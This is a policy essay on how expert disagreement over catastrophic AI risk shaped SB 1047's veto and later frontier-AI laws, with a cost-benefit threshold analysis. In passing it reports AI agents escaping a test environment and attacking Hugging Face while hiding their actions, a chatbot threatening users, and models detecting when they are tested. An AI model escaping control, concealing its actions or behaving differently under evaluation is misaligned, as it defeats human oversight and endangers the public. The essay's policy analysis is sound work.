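The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers would have had duties at each stage:

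1. Before training a model, they would have to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan.
2. Before releasing it, they would have to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. They could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.
3. From 2026 they would have to hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

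Nobody would have needed a licence, but employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a company could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

The bill's definition of critical harm doesn't mention extinction, so a legislator who found AI takeover absurd could still have supported every clause. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that the state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. In August Wiener weakened the bill on the industry's advice, dropping a proposed new regulator and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

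### An expert for every position

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but were confident that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing.

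Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, opposed the bill. So did Andrew Ng, who told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but this one was not. The most influential scientific opponent was probably Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would damage universities, small companies and open-source AI, which developers publish for others to use and modify, but she didn't argue that a catastrophe was impossible.

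Politicians who disliked the bill could therefore side with scientists who opposed it, rather than contradict scientists as a group. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and sided with Li. Eight other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. One of them, Ro Khanna, now wants an agreement with China on AI inspections and safety standards, so opposing the bill did not necessarily mean dismissing the danger.

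Industry groups used science more crudely. The technology trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical". They quoted what they called the latest independent academic research, according to which models like ChatGPT could not acquire new skills and so "pose no existential threat to humanity". This was one study, and other researchers in the field were saying the opposite. Even if it had been right, a model that only repeats what it has learned might still help someone make a weapon.

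Supporters of the bill quoted eminent scientists just as readily. But evenly divided expert opinion helps a bill's opponents, because they can block it by raising enough doubt at any one of three stages: the vote in either chamber or the signing.

### Proof first

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the most careful case for waiting. In a letter to Wiener, she wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and that nobody had yet developed the standardised tests a company would need to comply.

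In a second letter, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, wrote that AI safety researchers disagreed about the field's scope, categories and definitions (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They concluded that there was therefore no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law. This doesn't follow, because researchers can argue about what "AI safety" covers while agreeing that a company should check whether its model helps people make pathogens. Similarly, doctors can disagree about how to classify a group of diseases and still agree that hospitals should test for them.

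Lofgren's point about missing tests was stronger, since it is hard to comply with a duty that nobody knows how to measure. Wiener answered in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the federal standards agency had already published draft guidance, and that the largest companies had promised at the Seoul summit to conduct similar tests. He added that legislators who wait for completely clear standards will never pass anything.

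*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how industries called for more proof to resist rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, a strategy it calls the "Deny and Delay Playbook". It presents three unlabelled quotations and invites readers to guess who said each one. The speakers are a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a physicist arguing against climate action in 1990, and Lofgren and her colleagues on AI in 2024. The paper also reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for "evidence-based AI policy", including Li, had ties to companies and that the article did not disclose these ties.

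The quotations sound alike, but the situations differed. By 1965 researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and counted the deaths, so asking for more evidence meant ignoring the evidence that existed. In 2024 nobody had seen an AI catastrophe. A person could sincerely want more evidence about AI, and wouldn't be wrong just because they used a tobacco lobbyist's phrase.

### Other things to worry about

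Lofgren also complained that the bill ignored "demonstrable" harms such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Wiener replied that California's legislature votes on problems one bill at a time. It had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, about 30 of which were still pending, and many of them dealt with those harms. He noted that some companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed those bills.

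California could therefore have passed both kinds of law, at least in principle. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills on what he called specific, known risks. These may have made the veto easier, because he could reject another AI bill without seeming idle.

Brookings, which discloses unrestricted funding from Meta, justified the same ranking by citing limited resources. This reason makes sense for dividing a research budget, but it applies less well to a law that makes a few rich companies pay for their own tests.

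Concern about losing to China also competes with AI risk for attention, and it is harder to answer because it applies even if the danger is real. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". Lofgren and Eshoo made the point more mildly, writing that America's lead was "by no means guaranteed".

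### When few voters are watching

Politicians can ignore even a popular policy if voters rarely think about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but this concern has little effect on what they ask politicians to do.

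Trippenbach and colleagues argue that organised interests and officials decide the outcome of such issues more than public opinion does. They attribute AI's low priority mostly to psychology, such as people's reluctance to think about death, and not to disagreement between experts. Several of them work for groups that want to mobilise the public. The survey took place more than a year before the warnings of September 2026, so AI may rank higher now.

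AI companies disagreed about SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) explains that Anthropic gave the bill measured support after Wiener adopted some of the company's amendments. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it.

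The opponents also had better access to the governor. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. It also describes Google as a major donor to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. Donations don't show that money changed anyone's mind, and members of Congress from Silicon Valley have many constituents who build AI. But few voters were likely to punish Newsom for a veto, while the companies and investors would certainly have noticed if he had signed the bill.

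### Why did Newsom say no?

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and gave other reasons for refusing to sign:

- The bill picked out models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous.
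- It applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, without asking whether anyone was using it for something risky.
- Any state rules had to be "based on empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI was heading.

The first two objections are to the bill's drafting, and they would stand even if every scientist expected a catastrophe. One is that the bill is too narrow, and the other is that it is too broad. Both could be true if size is a bad guide to danger. Only the third objection depends on the evidence.

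Some other complaints about drafting were wrong. Li and Lofgren both said developers would need a "kill switch" that could turn off models other people had built on. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only models under their control, and Wiener had told Lofgren this in August. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists this among several provisions that opponents had misdescribed. Other objections were to things the bill did contain. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which agreed that AI safety rules were "critical", objected to the bill's liability provisions and its checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

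Lobbying probably mattered too. Observers cited by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed to efforts by technology and venture capital firms and to opposition from Congress. Twelve days before the veto, at a technology conference in San Francisco, Newsom said of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he was also weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

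Disagreement among scientists alone can't explain the veto. Legislators had heard the same dispute and passed the bill by about three to one. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier AI, though LeCun and Hinton were no closer to agreeing. The bill's content and the advice behind it were mainly what had changed. On the day of the veto, Newsom had asked Li and two other academics to help design better rules, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024).

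Disagreement among scientists probably helped the lobbying succeed. A governor looks bad if he vetoes a safety bill because investors dislike it. He looks much better if a famous Stanford professor dislikes it too, and he can then appoint her to find something better. If the scientists had been united, the companies could still have complained about cost, but Newsom would have had to explain why he trusted the companies over the entire field. Nobody can prove this from the public record, because politicians don't disclose how much each reason mattered to them.

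### Too early or too late

In June 2025, Newsom's advisers published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It built on the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and acting too late, which the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had described that January. The *International AI Safety Report* warned that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if AI suddenly became much more capable.

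Bengio and colleagues mention the danger of entrenching bad rules. A bad law can last for decades, because agencies defend their rules and companies that have paid to comply may like that newcomers must pay too. Extinction is certainly harder to undo, but the danger of bad rules is easy to underestimate because people often say that a bad law is easy to repeal.

Waiting is riskier when the evidence changes quickly. In July 2025 Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. A legislature that had relied on Brookings's judgement would have needed to draft, pass and enforce a law within about a year to catch up.

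Lawmakers can partly get around disagreement by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a rule. For example, a law could require a developer to add safeguards before release if its model helps untrained volunteers plan a dangerous pathogen much better than a search engine does. People who think this will never happen can easily accept the rule because they expect it never to apply. Another version requires developers to give evidence that a model is safe before they release it, so disagreement counts against the company instead of the regulator. Both versions need tests that detect the danger in time, which was Lofgren's objection.

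### How likely does a catastrophe have to be?

"The experts disagree, so we shouldn't act" assumes that the disagreement matters to the decision. Some simple arithmetic can test this. Suppose a safety measure costs C in total and cuts the risk of a catastrophe by a fraction r. If the catastrophe would cost L and has a probability p without the measure, the expected benefit is p × r × L. The measure is worth its cost if this is more than C, which means that

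p > C / (rL).

In an invented example, a law costs $20 billion and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5%, a small effect that would lower a 10% risk to 9.5%. The catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The law is worth passing if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.4%, which is $20 billion divided by $5 trillion (5% of $100 trillion).

| Whose estimate | Of what | Compared with 0.4% |
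|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment: 5% | Above |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within a decade: more than 10% | Above |
| US national security practitioners | Extinction within 50 years: more than half said below 1% | Could be either |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AI ends the world by 2030: 0% | Below |

Most of the famous disagreement makes no difference to the case for this law, because on these figures only people who put the risk below 0.4% have a reason to oppose it. Hinton usually puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but according to *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, his independent personal estimate is above 50%. That page is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence would kill everyone. Both of Hinton's numbers are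 above 0.4%, and so is the typical researcher's estimate, even if it should have been 2% instead of 5%.

Even a legislator who mostly believes the sceptics might have to support the law. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is zero, as the sceptics claim, and a 10% chance that it is 5%, her overall estimate of the risk is 0.5%. To reject the law, she has to be more than 92% sure that the sceptics are right.

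### The other numbers are disputed too

The result depends heavily on the invented figures. Nobody has measured how much SB 1047 would have reduced the risk, and a sceptic could reasonably choose less favourable numbers:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The law cuts the risk by 0.5%, not 5% | 4% |
| The law costs $1 trillion, not $20 billion | 20% |
| Both of these changes | 200%, so never worth it |
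| The loss is $1,000 trillion, not $100 trillion | 0.04% |

A law could also increase the risk. If strict American rules gave the lead to a more reckless developer abroad, r would be negative, and a higher probability of catastrophe, p, would make the law worse. Supporters and opponents can therefore agree on p and still vote differently.

Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about r and C. Lofgren and Eshoo thought r was close to zero because they expected developers to publish their models in other states, from which Californians could download them. They instead wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Li thought C was large because the bill would hold back universities and start-ups. A critic in Time thought discouraging open models would make AI less competitive and less safe, which would raise C and lower r. Bengio and his co-signatories thought C was small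 because the companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required.

Opponents who directly attacked the claim that AI is an existential risk tended to be less careful. *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024), from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies". Agreement among scientists would have answered that complaint but done little to answer Li's.

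The size of the loss, L, causes a different problem. $100 trillion is far too low for extinction if future generations count at all. But as L grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and the formula could then be used to justify almost any measure against almost any imaginable disaster, including a $20 billion defence against hostile aliens. The formula is therefore more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for deciding which laws to pass.

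### How much should weak evidence count?

Some critics would reject the calculation because it starts from a probability estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimating the probability of AGI risk "is not meaningful" because there is no past data to check the estimates against. The 5% does look fragile. When Karger and others tested a "1 in X" wording, people's answers fell so much that a similar drop would move almost any estimate in the table from above 0.4% to below it.

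Yet a legislator has to vote, and voting no on the example law only makes sense if she thinks the risk is below the threshold or disputes one of the other figures. She makes that judgement even if she refuses to name a probability. A reasonable compromise is to discount estimates that rest on weak evidence, but the formula doesn't determine by how much. Dividing the researchers' 5% by ten gives 0.5%, which still just meets the threshold, while dividing it by a hundred gives 0.05%, which doesn't.

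Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the disagreement is itself a bad sign. In a mature field, they write, experts don't disagree this much about how a machine works, and nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be catastrophic. An immature field is usually harmless, because physicists who still argue about the basics of matter can't build a bomb. But AI companies "grow" their systems through training without understanding how they work inside, so they can build something powerful before anyone agrees on what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still disagreeing about basic principles.

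This is a good reply to anyone who finds disagreement reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it doesn't prove their own view, and it also makes that view somewhat harder to defend. If the field is too immature for LeCun to be sure that AI will be safe, it is probably too immature for anyone to be sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves, but most legislators don't have the time or training to do so, which is why they ask whether the experts agree.

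A more modest position is that stricter laws should require stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues quote an article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, the one with the undisclosed company ties, which says that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. By that rule, a ban on superintelligence needs much better evidence than a duty to report accidents. The rule was hard to apply to SB 1047 because supporters considered the bill light-touch, while opponents considered it highly committal.

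Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is essential, but point out that companies control much of it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Governments that wait for proof of danger before requiring disclosure may never get that proof, because companies don't have to disclose it. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to produce evidence.

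Several parts of SB 1047 would have done this, and they were the parts its critics objected to least. Lofgren supported the whistleblower protections from the start. In their later letter, she and Eshoo praised the new public reporting requirements because these would help people see the "true risks" of frontier AI. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face might have counted as a safety incident under the bill, whose definition included a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. If it did, OpenAI would have had to report it to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, regardless of whether people agreed about the risk of extinction.

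## What have governments done without agreeing on the risk?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on the worst risks from frontier AI without settling how likely a catastrophe is. The laws mostly make companies publish safety plans, report accidents and, in Illinois, pay for outside audits. None requires a licence to train a model, and none pauses or bans frontier development.

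### Six sponsors, several reasons

On July 23, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, now the main AI safety bill before Congress. They gave quite different reasons for supporting it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to the AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that smaller companies would avoid "unnecessary federal red tape", a reason that could apply to almost any regulation.

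The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on why it is right. Incident reporting suits such agreement well, because people who expect AI to escape human control want early warning of it, while people who find that idea absurd may still think that a company whose software breaks into another company's network should have to report it.

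These agreements cover only measures that all the supporters favor for their own reasons, and a change in the details can end them. Another sponsor, the California Democrat Scott Peters, wanted one standard instead of "a fifty-state patchwork". If the bill let every state add its own rules, Peters would have less reason to support it, while people who fear a catastrophe might like it more.

### The ozone precedent

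Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer. Chemists had argued since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. But the hole over Antarctica was larger than their models had predicted, and some researchers thought air currents might explain it. About two weeks after the signing, an expedition that had flown instruments into the hole announced strong evidence that CFCs were causing it.

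The signatories had different motives. Some governments feared a rise in skin cancer. American chemical companies had long opposed controls, but they came to support an international limit, partly because they expected the United States to regulate them anyway and wanted their foreign rivals to be regulated too. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply.

The original protocol required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and to review the limits regularly as new evidence came in. A government with doubts could therefore agree to a moderate cut, knowing that the limits could change later. In 1990, when the cause was much clearer, the parties agreed to a complete phase-out.

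Their uncertainty was narrower than the uncertainty about AI, but the order of events is still useful to safety advocates. Governments set the first limits before they had proof, and an agreement too weak to solve the problem became the basis for one that did.

### Four laws on frontier AI

The three American state laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's written account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Illinois's law adds audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

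| Law | Whom it mainly covers | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, registration with the state, incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
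| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The maximum fines differ widely. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

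SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Legislators could support SB 53, like SB 1047, without fearing human extinction.

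The EU's term, systemic risk, is broader. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, as well as loss of control.

These definitions affect which incidents companies must report. In California, a loss of control counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers, because the agents tried to hide what they had done. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the injury condition and would require companies to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours. But the bill doesn't define the phrase, so a company could argue that an agent it shut down within a day was never out of control.

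### Why did these measures pass?

Governments have mostly accepted measures that help them learn more about AI and rejected measures that would stop companies from building it. This may be because legislators don't believe in the risk strongly enough to stop development, or because disclosure costs companies little. Leading companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, and California's maximum fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the framework rule covers. By contrast, SB 1047 could have cost a developer at least $10 million for a first violation that caused harm.

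New York provides some evidence that the cost to companies affects what governments do. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the bar on release and cut that maximum to $1 million. Industry had lobbied hard against the bill, while scientists were no less worried than before.

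The two explanations are closely linked, because the more a measure costs, the higher the risk its supporters have to believe in. In the invented example of a law like SB 1047, raising the cost from $20 billion to $1 trillion raised the chance of catastrophe needed to justify the law from 0.4% to 20%. AI researchers' median estimate falls between those two percentages. Disagreement about the risk therefore weakens the case for expensive measures much more than the case for cheap ones.

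A pause might also work much better than disclosure. If it cost $1 trillion but halved the risk, it would be worth having at any probability of catastrophe above 2%. Much of the disagreement is about whether a pause would work, for instance if China kept developing AI. People's beliefs about the size of the risk don't determine which policy they support. Amodei fears a catastrophe but opposes a pause, while Sanders wants a ban even though he is unsure about the danger.

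The pattern has exceptions. The EU can tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a systemic risk, and fine it for refusing. SB 1047, which failed in 2024, would have required audits, and Illinois enacted a law requiring them in July 2026. The Illinois legislature had passed the bill by early June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so the summer's break-ins can't explain the change.

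Even some Republicans have backed the FRONTIER Act, which would give the government the power to stop AI development. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains that the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the secretary made a new finding of danger. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. Sceptics can accept such a power more easily than a general pause because they expect the government will never need it.

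### How FRONTIER would work

The bill would place more duties on larger companies. Every frontier developer would have to report on its new models and disclose serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which would report at least every six months.

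The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the annual audit would check only whether a company had followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass easily. The licensed organisation would have the more useful job of judging whether the largest companies' safety practices were good enough.

That job would bring back the disagreement that the bill's sponsors have avoided. Under the bill, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier who shared Evan Hubinger's fears could hardly approve the next generation of models, while one who agreed with Jensen Huang would readily approve them. The government could influence the outcome by choosing which organisations to license.

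The bill is also less adaptable than the Montreal Protocol in one respect. Officials would review its size thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them, which would exempt more companies and models. If smaller models became dangerous, as Newsom warned they might in his veto of SB 1047, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. Officials could still tighten the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

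### Who gets to make the rules?

Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state ones, has been the hardest part of AI legislation in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Biometric Update reports that the White House has since argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The White House would let states keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect children.

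Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise in June 2026. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best federal attempt so far but said that Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted the bill to override state laws more narrowly and to give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

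The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would override fewer kinds of state law but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, displacing SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules.

Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group ARI, objects that the bill would preempt state laws immediately, while the market for licensed verifiers would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines support this objection, because companies would have a year after it became law to publish a federal safety framework. During that year, California's companies might have no legal duty to keep one. Congress could fix this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

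The argument for a single standard is still reasonable, since a frontier model is the same product in every state and fifty different audits would cost more without necessarily making it safer. But the states have passed three laws while Congress has passed none. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills during the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress overrides the states and then updates its own law as slowly, the rules will quickly become outdated.

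Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, offered an alternative on November 19. Their planned SAFE AI Act, published only as an outline, would also require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency. However, states could add stronger protections because the act would be, in Jacobs's words, "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy wants Utah to have that option.

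### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates expected a company that warns of human extinction to ask for more than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it asked for much less:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
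| Who checks the largest companies? | Licensed organisations | Evaluators that certify themselves |
| Who can block a model? | The commerce secretary, subject to later review | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Can officials set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| What happens to state frontier laws? | Overridden | Overridden, and states also could not suspend models over catastrophic risk |

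Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. This is a serious problem because companies would choose and pay their evaluators, although the draft would forbid payments that depend on the result.

The rules for blocking a model drew the angriest response. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The court would then have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thinks the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

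It makes sense to involve a court because a commerce secretary who serves the president could use an emergency power to punish a company the president dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic was trying to protect itself after the administration had targeted it. But a judge could prevent that abuse and still consider the danger to the public. Fear of political interference also doesn't explain why the draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

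Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praises its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to become law, and that some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legislative language (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

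Anthropic's leaders and their critics in this dispute both think AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about the law and about how far to trust the government with the power to stop it.

### Preparing without predicting

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan suggest a way to act that does not require expecting superintelligence. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

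Resilience is the ability to absorb damage and recover. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is safer whether criminals, a hostile state or a runaway AI agent shuts down its computers. Its managers can set up the paper system without agreeing on which of these is most likely. Resilience also doesn't require a treaty with China or a test that detects dangerous models in advance.

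The main objection to these measures is that they would not stop a loss of control. Paper records help with an attack that ends, but much less against a system that keeps finding new weaknesses, copies itself and learns from each failure. In the strict sense, a loss of control begins after recovery has failed. Incident reports have the same weakness, since a report within 72 hours is useful only if people can still act on it.

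Resilience can still prevent a smaller failure from becoming permanent. In the attack on Hugging Face, the company's own defences worked when the developer's had failed. Whether such defences would work against much more capable agents depends on how quickly the agents' abilities grow compared with everyone else's defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are more hopeful about this than Amodei because of their view of the pace of change.

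Institutional reform might do more against a slower kind of catastrophe, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. This could happen without any model escaping or attacking anyone, so a company could pass every safety test while it was going on. Laws that keep a named person responsible for decisions about welfare, policing or war would make this harder, and many people who think superintelligence is a fantasy already support them.

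## How do safety advocates try to win agreement, and does it work?

Safety advocates have tried both to reduce disagreement about AI risk and to make progress despite it. They have contributed to scientific reviews, briefed lawmakers, gathered signatures, tested slogans and paid for election campaigns. Most Americans now say they are worried that AI could threaten humanity, but there is little sign that many of them vote based on that worry. It is also hard to show how many people any one of these efforts persuaded.

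### A scientific report for governments

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 governments and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, which commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers had the final say. The report reviews the evidence but doesn't recommend policies.

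Unlike the IPCC, Bengio's team doesn't need governments to approve its wording, so it can publish every year and describe a danger without first persuading any of them. However, no government has to stand by the report. The United States backed the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second, Time reported.

The 2026 edition is hard to dismiss as the work of one camp. Bengio's fellow contributors include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of the probability of catastrophe are not meaningful, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take AI Impacts' survey. Contributing to a long review doesn't mean agreeing with all of it, and sceptics can fairly point out that Bengio has campaigned for regulation, including SB 1047.

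People who disagree this much can share a report because it describes their disagreement without settling it. The report says some experts find loss of control implausible and others find it likely. It is more definite about what researchers have observed, such as models' increasing ability to detect when they are being tested, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is absurd can still accept that finding.

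The clearest sign of the report's influence comes from California, where Newsom's advisers built on the first edition's "evidence dilemma" and he signed a law on frontier AI about three months later. The report had less effect on the summits it was meant to inform. Its first and second editions came out shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits, respectively, but neither summit's declaration mentioned loss of control.

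### One lawmaker at a time

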